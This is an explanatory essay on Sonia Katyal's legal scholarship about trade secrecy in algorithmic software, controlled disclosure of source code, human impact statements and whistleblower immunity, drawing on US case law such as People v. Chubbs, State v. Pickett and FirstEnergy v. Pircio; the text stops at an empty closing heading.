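# Sonia Katyal on source code secrecy, private accountability and judicial review of AI

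## Katyal's subject and the law behind it

Sonia Katyal is a professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, who writes about intellectual property, civil rights and technology. In three works published between 2019 and 2022, she asks what US law can do for people affected by software that now helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare benefit or parole. These people often cannot find out how the software reached its result, because the company that wrote it owns it and keeps it secret.

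In *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, published in the Cornell Law Review, Katyal (2019) argues for controlled disclosure, which would let a limited number of people inspect secret code where the public interest requires it. Thomson Reuters picked the article for its 2020 anthology of intellectual property scholarship. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the UCLA Law Review the same year as the Cornell article, focuses on the companies themselves. It proposes human impact statements (written studies of an algorithm's effects on different groups) and a larger role for whistleblowers, who already have some immunity under federal trade secret law. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Katyal (2022) borrows a theory of judicial review from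 the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely. The UCLA article and the Daedalus essay were also posted to arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in January 2026. Despite the 2026 date, both texts predate ChatGPT, and most of their examples are systems that score, rank or predict.

### From the early internet to AI

Katyal came to AI through property law. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, early in the Biden administration, she recalled starting law school as the internet was beginning, when nobody was sure how regulation or civil rights would apply to it. She practiced law, then spent most of her academic career studying how trademark, copyright, patent and trade secret law include some communities and exclude others. The profile *Sonia Katyal* by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society mentions studies of copyright enforcement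 as a form of surveillance, of activist artists and trademark law, and of gender in the law on fan-made works. She also wrote on LGBTQ rights, and the two subjects now overlap in AI, where systems that sort everyone into male or female leave out transgender and non-binary people.

Katyal told Stanford HAI that she now asks the same question about AI that she used to ask about property: "who is left in and who is left out?" She was worried that the data behind AI systems often fail to represent the population, and that a handful of very large companies hold most of those data.

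Katyal became less optimistic about those companies while she was writing the UCLA article. When she began it in 2015 or 2016, about when she moved from Fordham Law School to Berkeley, she was fairly hopeful that firms would think broadly about the technology they were building. The 2016 election and the months after it showed how badly companies had underestimated disinformation on their own platforms. By the time of the interview, she said it was an open question how much self-regulation to expect. The published article still looks to private industry, but because state and federal legislators were reluctant to act and Katyal thought it sensible to see what could be done without them.

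The Daedalus essay describes her as associate dean of faculty development and research, holder of the Haas chair, and codirector of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. A later brochure on faculty scholarship, Berkeley Law (2024), lists her as Roger J. Traynor Distinguished Professor of Law and faculty co-director of the center, with no dean's title. She shares the co-directorship with many colleagues, as the center's *2022-2023 BCLT Annual Bulletin* counts 18 full-time law faculty as its directors. She remains active on the subject. *Shaping the future of tech policy*, a report by the University of California research institute CITRIS on its December 2025 symposium, lists her on a panel about technical routes to AI accountability.

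### Code as property

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read and check. They could see a rule such as "subtract five points if the applicant has moved house twice this year" there. Another program then translates the source code into object code, the ones and zeroes that the machine runs, which people can hardly read. A company can therefore sell a working program and keep the rule secret.

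Three bodies of law can protect such a program, and they differ in how much the owner has to reveal.

| | What it protects | Must the owner disclose? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The code as written, but not the idea or method behind it | No. Protection begins when the programmer writes the code | Decades |
| Patent | A new, useful and non-obvious invention | Yes. The application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it | Generally 20 years from filing |
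| Trade secret | Information that is not generally known, has value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable precautions | No. Public disclosure destroys the right | As long as the secret holds |

Under the patent bargain, an inventor teaches the public something and gets a temporary monopoly in return. The abstract of Katyal's Cornell article starts from the Supreme Court's statement of that bargain in *Lear v. Adkins*, which says that ideas in general circulation belong to everyone unless a valid patent covers them. Trade secret law has no such exchange. It lets rivals work out the secret independently or by taking apart a product they bought lawfully, but a person scored by an algorithm can rarely do either.

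In the interview with Stanford HAI, Katyal said that copyright and patent law both favor sharing information with the public, while trade secrecy has become the default protection for AI. Her claim about sharing is clearly true of patents but weaker than she suggests for copyright, since an owner can hold a copyright in code that no outsider ever reads.

### What the Constitution requires, and of whom

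Katyal's subject involves two constitutional guarantees. One is due process, which requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to contest a decision before it takes away their liberty or property. "Property" here includes some welfare benefits and some public jobs. A number alone is of little use as notice, because someone whose benefits shrank after a program gave her a lower score cannot say that the score is wrong without knowing what went into it. Katyal argues that AI's opacity makes it nearly impossible to identify all the variables behind a decision.

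The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection bars the government from treating groups differently without adequate justification. Courts require a very strong justification when the government classifies people by race.

Both guarantees bind the government. The Fourteenth Amendment expressly applies to the states, and the Fifth, which also guarantees due process, restrains the federal government. A bank, landlord or private employer that uses a biased scoring tool does not normally violate either guarantee. Courts make narrow exceptions, for example when a private body takes over a function that has traditionally belonged to government alone. A government agency that buys its software from a company is still bound by the Constitution, although the company usually is not.

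Companies do have to obey statutes. Federal civil rights laws forbid discrimination in employment, housing and credit, whoever commits it, and they allow two kinds of claim.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. The UCLA article gives the example of a charge that the American Civil Liberties Union filed against Facebook in September 2018 with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The ACLU contended that one of Facebook's advertising tools let employers show job ads, for roofing and driving among other work, only to men. Two years earlier, reporters had found that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by "ethnic affinity," a category that Katyal reads as a euphemism for race. Facebook at first defended the category, then withdrew it for housing, credit and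 employment ads. The women and non-binary job seekers behind the 2018 charge were hard to find because, as their lawyer said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer's rule that is neutral on its face can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. This happens when the rule produces a worse outcome for a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court recognized the claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance.

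The difference matters for software because, as Katyal notes, an algorithm can produce a disparate impact that its designer never intended, which makes intent hard to prove. A constitutional claim requires that proof, since the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal results alone do not violate equal protection. Disparate impact claims, which fit algorithms best, therefore exist only under some statutes. In April 2025, after Katyal wrote, an executive order made enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority for federal agencies, though an order cannot repeal a statute and private plaintiffs can still sue.

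### Two ways bias gets into data

A machine learning system is a program that derives its rules from past examples, so flaws in the examples are likely to appear in the rules. Katyal distinguishes two ways this can happen. She takes the distinction from Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker's 2016 AI Now Report and uses it in both the UCLA article and the Daedalus essay.

The first is faulty collection, which produces data that misrepresent the world. Katyal cites an international beauty contest judged by AI, which drew about 6,000 entries from more than a hundred countries. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, mainly, she reports, because the training data did not include enough people of color. Too much data about a group can also do harm. In the Daedalus essay she describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a Pennsylvania system for deciding which families need attention from child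 welfare services. Black families were more likely to be referred over seemingly innocuous events such as a missed doctor's appointment, and so were likely to be overrepresented in the data.

The second way is harder to see because the records accurately reflect an unequal world. Katyal's example, again from the AI Now Report, is a system that predicts career success from promotion data in an industry that systematically promoted men instead of women.

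Suppose a company had 100 men and 100 women of equal ability, and promoted 40 of the men and 20 of the women. Its records of this are accurate. A program that learns from them to predict promotion will rate the men's chances at twice the women's, which is correct for this company but misleading if someone uses it as a measure of talent. More records from the same company would only increase the program's confidence in the same prediction. Deleting the column for sex may not help much either, since career breaks, part-time work or the name of a college can stand in for it. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose work on data mining Katyal relies on, list such proxies among the main ways models become discriminatory.

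The promotion case is hypothetical, but researchers have measured the same effect in language. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan (2017), whom Katyal also cites, studied word embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near them in large bodies of text. "Female" and "woman" were more closely associated with the home, the arts and the humanities, while "male" and "man" were more closely associated with mathematics and engineering. These associations reflected how people write, not errors in collecting the text.

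Faulty data collection and accurate records of an unequal world need different remedies. Faulty collection can often be fixed, at least in principle, by "cleaning the data" or improving the method, such as by photographing more people, correct­ing errors or weighting the sample. Accurate records have no error to correct, so somebody has to decide that the program should not reproduce the past, and what it should aim at instead. Katyal says that such structural remedies raise complex political questions. They also raise legal ones. An employer that adjusts scores by sex or race to even out the results risks a disparate treatment claim from the people who lose by it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it. Fear of a disparate impact suit was not enough without strong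 evidence that the city would have lost one. Katyal asks in the UCLA article whether to redesign the algorithm or civil rights law, and that question is hard to answer in cases like these.

In practice the two kinds overlap. More photographs of people of color might not have fixed the beauty contest if the human judgments of attractiveness behind it were prejudiced. The Allegheny data may be skewed because people report Black families more readily, which is both a flaw in the data and a fact about the world. Designers also choose which features to include and how to weigh one type of error against another. The distinction is still useful because a vendor who promises to have cleaned the data has addressed only one of the two kinds.

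### Private vendors, public decisions

Governments use such systems widely. In the United States, Katyal writes, the Social Security Administration uses algorithms to help evaluate benefits claims, the Internal Revenue Service uses them to choose taxpayers for audit, police departments use them to forecast where crime will occur, and courts and parole boards use them to estimate who will reoffend. She borrows the legal scholar Aziz Huq's distinction between targeting (whom to investigate, where to send aid) and adjudication, where the software stands in for a judge's decision. She adds forensic tools, such as programs that analyze breath alcohol, which supply evidence while a person still decides whether someone broke the law.

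Private companies developed many of these tools and treat the workings as their property. When a citizen or a defendant asks to inspect one, the vendor can claim a trade secret. Katyal calls this use of secrecy to shield systems of public importance "information insulation." She quotes Ellen Goodman and Robert Brauneis, who study local governments' use of algorithms, warning that "the opacity of the algorithm enables corporate capture of public power." The agency must answer for a decision it may not understand, while the vendor who does understand it owes the citizen no due process. When a company uses the software for its own hiring or credit decisions, the Constitution mostly does not apply.

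Katyal concludes that people can be governed by biased decisions without ever realizing it. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell which kind of bias is at work, and therefore which remedy to seek. Source code alone would not always show this. In the promotion example, the code could be flawless, and a reviewer would need to see the personnel records and the scores that men and women received to find anything wrong.

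## Source code secrecy and controlled disclosure

Katyal opens *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* with a New York City bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of any program they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The City Council's technology committee held a hearing on the bill in October 2017. The city's technology department objected to parts of it, and critics warned that publication would expose city systems to attack. In December the council passed a much narrower law, which set up a task force to study the question.

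The task force produced little, and some members complained that the city would not tell them enough about the systems its agencies used. The task force's November 2019 report recommended a central body to oversee automated decisions, and the mayor created a post for an algorithms officer the same month. Since 2022 a separate law has required agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year, but the city never adopted the duty to publish code.

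### How software became secret

In the 1960s programmers often shared source code, since many worked in universities or corporate research labs. Firms that sold software usually wrote it for one client and kept it confidential by contract. In the middle of the decade, the Copyright Office began registering programs under its "rule of doubt," accepting applications without vouching that a court would uphold the copyrights. Applicants had to deposit the full source code.

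The Copyright Office registered only about 1,200 programs between 1966 and 1978, which Katyal attributes to fear of disclosure. That is plausible, but software also had hardly any mass market yet, and the law was unsettled. Large hardware makers held most of the registrations. They earned more from machines than from programs, so they had less to lose from disclosing code.

Companies needed more than contracts once they were selling the same program to thousands of strangers. Congress wrote computer programs into the Copyright Act in 1980, and courts soon confirmed that copyright covered object code too. Companies wanted this protection without depositing their source code. In 1989 the Copyright Office let them file just the first and last 25 pages of source code with the trade secrets blocked out, as long as the blocked parts were smaller than what remained. (Katyal credits this decision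 to Congress in one passage and, correctly, to the office in the next.) At 50 lines a page, an applicant with a 100,000-line program would file 2.5% of it, less the blocked-out parts.

Katyal builds on Gibson's *Once and Future Copyright* (2005), which describes how odd it is that software can have both copyright and trade secrecy. A novelist has to show readers the text to sell it, but a software company can sell a program without revealing its source code. Gibson thought software should get copyright or trade secrecy, but not both. He proposed bringing back the old conditions for copyright, including publication and deposit.

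Patents might have made software less secret, since an applicant has to explain the invention. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), a case about synthetic crystals, the Supreme Court held that state trade secret law could coexist with federal patent law. The Court reasoned that trade secrecy offered so much weaker protection that anyone with a clearly patentable invention would choose a patent.

Katyal, following the trade secret scholar Sharon Sandeen, doubts that this still holds for software. In 1974 the Patent Office kept failed applications confidential. It now publishes most applications after 18 months, so an applicant can lose the secret without getting a patent. Developers also find it hard to predict whether they will get a patent. A rival can analyze a crystal more easily than code that the owner never releases.

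Courts have changed the rules on software patents several times. In 1972 the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method of converting numbers, but in 1981 it allowed one on a computer-controlled process for curing rubber. In 1998 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled that business methods run on computers could be patented. Yearly applications rose from 1,320 in 1998 to more than 10,000 in 2008. The Supreme Court then made such patents harder to get in *Bilski* (2010) and *Alice* (2014), both of which concerned ways of managing financial risk. Under *Alice*, running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable unless the applicant adds something inventive.

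*Bilski* and *Alice* gave companies one more reason to prefer secrecy, but Katyal's own evidence suggests that reversing the two decisions would open very little code. Patent applicants did not have to disclose source code even during the software patent boom. She quotes a 1991 observation by the programmer Richard Stallman and others that companies with software patents still shipped only machine code.

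Her comparison of the time and money that patents and secrecy require is more convincing. Getting a patent takes lawyers' fees and years of argument with an examiner. The software may be obsolete by the time the patent is granted, and the owner then has to sue to enforce it. Secrecy requires no application. The company ships object code, as it would anyway, and forbids customers to reverse engineer it.

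### Secrets that nobody can check

The paradox in Katyal's title is that code with public origins and public consequences can stay private. Programmers build on industry standards and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Katyal cites evidence that more than two-thirds of companies use open-source code in their proprietary software. Generally known information cannot be a trade secret, but outsiders need to read the code to tell whether it qualifies, and the owner refuses to show it to them on the grounds that it is a trade secret. In one drunk-driving case she mentions, supposedly proprietary breathalyzer software turned out to consist of widely available open-source code.

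This matters most under what Katyal calls closed code governance, where a government hands its functions to automated systems that the public cannot inspect. In 2005 North Carolina required makers of voting machines to place their source code in escrow with a state-approved third party. Diebold Election Systems fought the requirement in court and then left the state rather than comply.

Trade secret law developed around disputes in which an employee leaves with a formula or a rival steals one. In the cases Katyal groups under "information insulation," by contrast, the person asking for the code wants to investigate it, has usually never had a contract with the owner, and is often opposing the government. Courts have still tended to defer to the owner. A Nebraska court refused to order disclosure of breathalyzer code to a defendant because the manufacturer had it and the state did not, reasoning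 that would let a state keep evidence from defendants by buying the technology from a vendor.

*People v. Chubbs* (2015) is her main example from DNA testing. California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder. A conventional laboratory had calculated that about one in 10,000 Black people would match the DNA sample by chance. TrueAllele, a program sold by Cybergenetics, calculated that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The defense asked for the source code. Cybergenetics replied that its published method and validation studies were enough to judge the program. The appeals court agreed, holding that Chubbs had not shown a specific need for the code.

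TrueAllele uses more of the data in a mixed sample than older methods do, so the gap between the two numbers does not prove an error. Validation studies are also real evidence, because they test a program on samples with known answers, but they can miss faults that appear only in unusual samples. Errors in STRmix, a competing program, changed the reported statistics in more than sixty cases, and its developer now gives defense teams access to the code. The court's test is also hard to meet, because a defendant has to explain why he needs code he has never seen.

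In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), which Katyal relies on for much of her discussion of criminal law, Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognize any trade secret privilege in criminal cases, because an order restricting who sees the code already protects the owner. Katyal makes a broader diagnosis, tracing source code secrecy back to copyright and patent law. Wexler's argument is more useful to someone on trial, since a judge can reject the privilege without waiting for intellectual property reform.

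### Six routes to disclosure

Katyal favors controlled disclosure, which means deciding case by case who may see the code, how much of it, when and for what purpose. She does not want all code published, because hackers could use it to attack voting systems and people could game a formula once they knew it. She discusses six ways to control disclosure.

The most sweeping proposal would make owners choose a single form of protection for each feature of a program, so that nobody could combine the benefits of patent, copyright and secrecy. Katyal acknowledges that companies might choose secrecy if a copyright or patent required full disclosure.

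Katyal is more hopeful about reviving the copyright deposit in a limited form. Owners would deposit their code with state officials or court-appointed experts where the public interest is strong, and others could inspect it under set conditions. Japan's trade ministry once proposed a similar scheme, with 15 years of protection, compulsory deposit and licenses in the public interest. The plan failed after the US government objected.

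Procurement needs no change in intellectual property law, because a government can set its terms before it buys. Here Katyal draws on research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman. A contract in Florida required the Arnold Foundation, which had developed a tool for assessing defendants before trial, to mark whatever it considered a trade secret or risk losing the right to object to disclosure. The foundation would have preferred broader secrecy but signed. In Illinois, a contractor transferred all its intellectual property under the contract to the state. I find this the most practical of the six for ordinary citizens, though

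 it depends on officials who think to ask.

Katyal also wants governments to open their own code. A 2016 federal policy required agencies to release at least 20% of new custom code as open source, and Boston promised to make whatever it built for its new website "open by default." Such policies cover code that a government writes or commissions, but not licensed products such as TrueAllele.

The two remaining reforms apply once a dispute is in court. One would make owners identify their secrets precisely. California already requires this of plaintiffs in trade secret suits before they can demand documents from the other side. Katyal would add a step from copyright cases, in which the court filters out the parts of a program that nobody can own. The lawyers Charles Tait Graves and Brian Range give an example of why precision matters. Suppose a company claims seven algorithms as secrets, but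 five are public knowledge. If it can keep regrouping them so that each group contains at least one real secret, it can claim the public ones too. Graves and Range would require the owner to mark the exact lines of code.

Protective orders let lawyers and experts examine source code without releasing it. Judges use them routinely in patent and trade secret suits. In a 2014 dispute involving Monsanto, the court allowed only counsel and expert consultants to see the code, on password-protected machines with no internet connection. Katyal finds it striking that companies fighting over money get this access while criminal defendants often do not. The difference is hard to justify, because a defendant is much less likely than a competitor to profit from the code. But protective orders help only people who are already in court and can pay an expert.

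### Two New Jersey cases

*State v. Chun* (2008) shows that a controlled review can find flaws in source code without making the code public. Drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing device made by Dräger. The company at first resisted but then agreed to let independent software firms examine the code. Reviewers for the two sides disagreed about how serious its flaws were. They found that the program's detection of catastrophic errors had been switched off, a finding Katyal cites, and that a bug could distort results when a driver gave a third breath sample. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted the device as generally reliable but ordered corrections. These improved the machine, though most of the drivers gained little from the case.

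A New Jersey appeals court went further in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case that depended on TrueAllele. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defense inspect the code, but only on terms that included limiting it to handwritten notes and imposing a million-dollar liability for leaks. The court ordered access for the defense's experts under a protective order, along with records of testing and bugs. It reasoned that nobody could judge whether the program carried out the science correctly unless the code was independently examined. The ruling is close to what Katyal proposed and the opposite of *Chubbs*, but it does not bind courts outside New Jersey.

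### What the code leaves out

Unlike a breathalyzer, which follows rules that programmers wrote, a machine learning system relies on numerical weights derived from its training data, so its code alone may explain little, as in the promotion example. Katyal concedes that source code is only a partial solution, and in a footnote she names the secrecy of training data as an important subject for future research. She still considers code an essential starting place, a view that is more persuasive for DNA software than for a trained model.

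The best-known investigation she cites did not use source code. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, by comparing the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Katyal reports that only 20% of the people predicted to commit future crimes did so. That figure was for violent crime, and the figure for crimes of all kinds was 61%.

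ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The vendor answered that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Researchers then showed that an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy both standards when the groups have different rates of rearrest. That debate required only scores and arrest records, but an individual challenging his own score may need to know how the program works. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whose case Wexler described, believed that one wrong answer on his COMPAS form had hurt his chance of parole, but he could not prove that it mattered without knowing how the program weighed it.

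Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, explains why machine learning makes secrecy stronger. A company can keep the most valuable parts, the data and the model, on its own servers, and customers who see only the results can rarely reconstruct either. Fromer cites Katyal on why secrecy became attractive but gives a different account of the earlier history. Until recently, she writes, software companies were reluctant to rely heavily on trade secrecy because programmers could partly reconstruct source code from the object code they bought, a risk that cloud computing removed. If she is right, recent technology explains more of the secrecy than Katyal's legal history suggests.

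Fromer is mainly concerned with competition. She warns that abolishing trade secret protection would not by itself make anything public, and companies might spend more on guarding their data. Lawmakers who want disclosure have to require it. She considers such a requirement for training data and models, but notes that it could weaken the incentive to innovate.

A California law has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued days before the law took effect, arguing among other things that the law forced it to give up trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. Controlled disclosure could give a few experts much more detail than these public summaries.

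### From secrecy to seclusion

Katyal returned to the subject with Graves, whose work on identifying trade secrets she had used in the Cornell article. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that private actors are turning trade secret law into a general tool for concealment, well beyond its traditional role in market competition. Software is now one of many examples, which also include companies that treat the diversity of their workforce as a secret.

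A reviewer in the online journal Jotwell called the article a "monumental service" to researchers. It also won the McCarthy Scholarship Award, which its authors marked with a lecture at Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law's *The Future of Trade Secret Law* (2022). The writer and activist Cory Doctorow brought the argument to readers outside law schools. In *How trade secrets swallowed your right to know*, Doctorow (2023) highlights the article's suggestion that a company should have to show that it owns or licenses the information it claims. An employer would struggle to do that for the racial makeup of its staff, since the workers know their own race. Doctorow also proposes that governments make contractors promise not to use trade secrecy to obstruct public records requests, which is close to the procurement reform in Katyal's Cornell article.

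Later historical work by Kapczynski (2022), a Yale law professor who thanks Katyal for comments, describes largely forgotten Supreme Court cases that give Katyal's side an older precedent. In these cases, from the height of laissez-faire, the justices rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know.

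## Impact statements and whistleblowers inside companies

Controlled disclosure happens only if a judge, a legislature or a contracting official orders it. In her January 2019 UCLA article, Katyal turns to the companies that build the systems and to their employees, who can already see the code and the data.

Katyal's article is best read as arguing that relying on the state alone is a mistake, and that while legislators do nothing, some accountability has to come from inside the industry. She sometimes overstates this claim. In one sentence she writes that society must look elsewhere "instead of looking to the government," but in the next paragraph she concedes that government intervention "would be much more effective."

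### Why existing law falls short

Katyal begins with discrimination law, which she finds disappointing. Following Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, she worries that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about New Haven's discarded firefighters' exam, leaves employers little room to repair a biased model, because they must first check who belongs to which group, and the repair may therefore count as disparate treatment. Even a plaintiff who proves a disparity can lose if the model predicts job performance well.

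Pauline Kim, an employment law scholar whom Katyal cites in a footnote, reads *Ricci* more narrowly. In Kim's view, New Haven took away results that particular people had already earned, while an employer that corrects a model for future applicants takes nothing from anyone. On that reading, employers should look for bias before they put a model into use.

US privacy law does not fill the gap. Katyal draws on Paul Schwartz and Karl-Nikolaus Peifer's comparison of the European Union and the United States. In their account, the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right against companies as well as governments, while the US treats the individual as a consumer who trades personal data. American protection is a patchwork of statutes that relies on notice and consent. One study Katyal cites found that over 90% of more than 80,000 health-related web pages shared visitors' information with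 third parties, often beyond the reach of the health privacy statute. Consent also does little to protect people from discrimination they do not know about.

Due process rarely binds a private company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights against companies that make fully automated decisions, but Katyal notes that under similar earlier laws, German and Austrian courts had let companies limit their explanations to protect trade secrets. The EU's highest court has since made this harder, ruling in a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, which is close to controlled disclosure.

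### Codes and human impact statements

Professional codes of conduct are the mildest of Katyal's remedies. The Association for Computing Machinery published seven principles in 2017, including awareness of bias, a way for people to challenge decisions, and records that an auditor could use. The British Computer Society's code tells members not to discriminate. These codes don't give rejected job applicants a right to see any information. Katyal, who belonged to a working group on algorithmic bias at the IEEE, another professional body, thinks codes deserve serious consideration but would work best with regulators involved.

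The human impact statement asks for more. It has three elements:

- **A substantive commitment.** The company promises fairness and accountability as results, and does not merely promise to follow a procedure.
- **Separate roles.** One person or team writes the algorithm and another is responsible for minimizing disparate impact.
- **Review before and after deployment.** Both reviews cover the training data as well as the algorithm.

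The first element, a substantive commitment, matters more than Katyal's account of environmental law suggests. She writes that environmental impact statements require certain actions when they reveal harm. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the main federal statute only requires agencies to study the harm before they act, after which they may go ahead. Without a substantive commitment, an impact statement could likewise let a company study a harm and then go ahead.

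The second element rests on a misreading of the GDPR. Katyal describes the "controller" as an entity separate from the organization that processes the data, and wants a similar division between controller and programmer. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. An employer that runs its own hiring model is the controller, and its programmers work for it. The controller must be able to demonstrate compliance, but it is not an independent reviewer because it answers for its own decisions. The data protection officer would have been a better model, since that officer advises on impact assessments, reports to top management and may not take instructions on how to do the job.

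She also overstates the regulator's role. A company has to consult the regulator only if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The company does not have to publish the assessment, which she acknowledges is a weakness.

For the review before deployment, she lists six criteria, adapted mostly from work by Selbst and by Marc Roark. The company should:

1. identify the groups that the system may affect;
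2. identify how uncertainty and statistical error affect each group;
3. study whether the decision will harm a group;
4. look for reasonable, less discriminatory alternatives or ways to reduce the harm;
5. consider each alternative in enough detail for reviewers to compare them;
6. name the alternative it prefers and explain the choice.

Her instructions for the later review are much less detailed. She calls for rigorous techniques to improve accuracy, fairness and transparency, but does not specify how often a company should repeat the review, who should read it or what happens if the company does nothing.

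### A hiring model on paper

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a hiring model on past applicants. The model selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 30 of 150 women (20%).

The groups in this test are men and women, though a full statement would also cover race, age and other traits. On the second criterion, if the model treated the two groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred. The true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 19 percentage points. On the third criterion, women's selection rate is two-thirds of men's, below the four-fifths that federal guidelines adopted in 1978 as a rough warning sign. At the men's rate, the model would have selected 45 women.

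Looking for alternatives, the team finds that the model lowers applicants' scores for career breaks. A version without that feature selects 54 men (27%) and 36 women (24%), which raises the ratio to 89%. By the company's own measure, this version would produce one fewer good hire out of 90. The company now has to write down which version it prefers and why.

If a company keeps the first version, it has also recorded rejecting a less discriminatory one. That could decide a lawsuit, since an applicant can win a disparate impact case by showing that the employer refused an alternative that served its needs with less harm. Selbst makes the same connection in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), arguing that hiring cases depend on why the employer chose one target, dataset or product over another, and that employers have had no regulatory incentive to record their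 reasons. Such a record also gives a company a reason not to look too closely, or to have its lawyers run the review and then claim privilege.

### Who may receive a secret

Katyal turns to whistleblowers because a company may write a self-serving impact statement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 mainly gave owners of trade secrets a new right to sue in federal court, but it also gave immunity to some people who reveal them. A person is immune from federal and state trade secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal.

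The statutory text published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office also extends the immunity to contractors and consultants. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from an employee they did not notify. The immunity does not cover breaking into files.

Suppose the company deploys the first version of its model, and an engineer copies the test results and the relevant code. If she gives them to a lawyer in confidence to find out whether the company is breaking employment law, the company should lose any trade secret claim against her. She only has to suspect a violation. The lawyer can pass the material to a government agency.

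The DTSA's immunity does not apply if she gives the same files to a reporter, an academic, a campaign group or the public. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes the case of Joshua Callington, an auditor at the inspection company UL who became a named source for a New York Times article on child labor and gave the paper confidential files. UL fired him and sued. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois agreed that the subject was of public interest but held that whistleblower laws did not protect him from liability for giving the files to the press. According to the law firm's summary, the ruling concerned his confidentiality agreements, not the DTSA.

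The limit also excludes Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower with whom Katyal opens her article, because he told the Guardian how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal admires the DTSA's narrow list of permitted recipients because lawyers and officials have duties to keep secrets, so a company loses little if the whistleblower's suspicion proves wrong. She also points out that an EU directive on trade secrets has broader exceptions, covering freedom of expression and the disclosure of misconduct in the public interest.

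### Immunity in court

Her article had almost no case law to draw on. The strongest ruling for whistleblowers came two years later, in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for an outside auditor of FirstEnergy, an energy company caught up in a bribery scandal. He downloaded 57 confidential files and gave them to his lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies argued that the immunity covered disclosing secrets but not acquiring them by exceeding authorized access. The judge rejected this argument, reasoning that it would be close to nonsensical to protect a whistleblower for handing over a document but punish him for having it. Any mixed motives on Pircio's part did not matter either, because nothing in the complaint indicated that he had shared the files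 more widely.

Pircio won early because the companies made the unusual mistake of attaching to their complaint a letter in which his lawyer explained who had received the files. Other employees have had to keep litigating. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had carried out boxes of documents and said he was considering a whistleblower action. The court refused to dismiss Unum's suit because it could not tell what he had given his lawyer or why. Courts reached similar results in a sex discrimination dispute in 2018 and a disability discrimination dispute in 2020.

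An employee who has already sued is better placed to claim whistleblower immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) describes a woman who was suing the drug maker Lannett for sex and disability discrimination. Lannett countersued over documents she had given her lawyers, and the judge dismissed its DTSA claim. Her own lawsuit showed which violations she suspected.

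The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio treated the Defend Trade Secrets Act's whistleblower immunity as a defense, which an employee can usually establish only after both sides have exchanged evidence. This weakens the immunity considerably. *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that Congress wanted more than a defense at trial, because the risk and cost of being sued are enough to keep people quiet. The judge also dismissed the remaining state law claims, including part of a contract claim, without deciding them, so the companies could bring them again in state court.

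Katyal wanted a matching exception to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. That exception has become less necessary since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the law by misusing information they are entitled to open. The engineer would be safe under that law if the test results were in her own team's folder, but perhaps not if she got around a password to reach them.

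The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) does not stop a company from firing a whistleblower. She would need another law for that protection, such as the ban on retaliation in Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute.

### Is bias like fraud?

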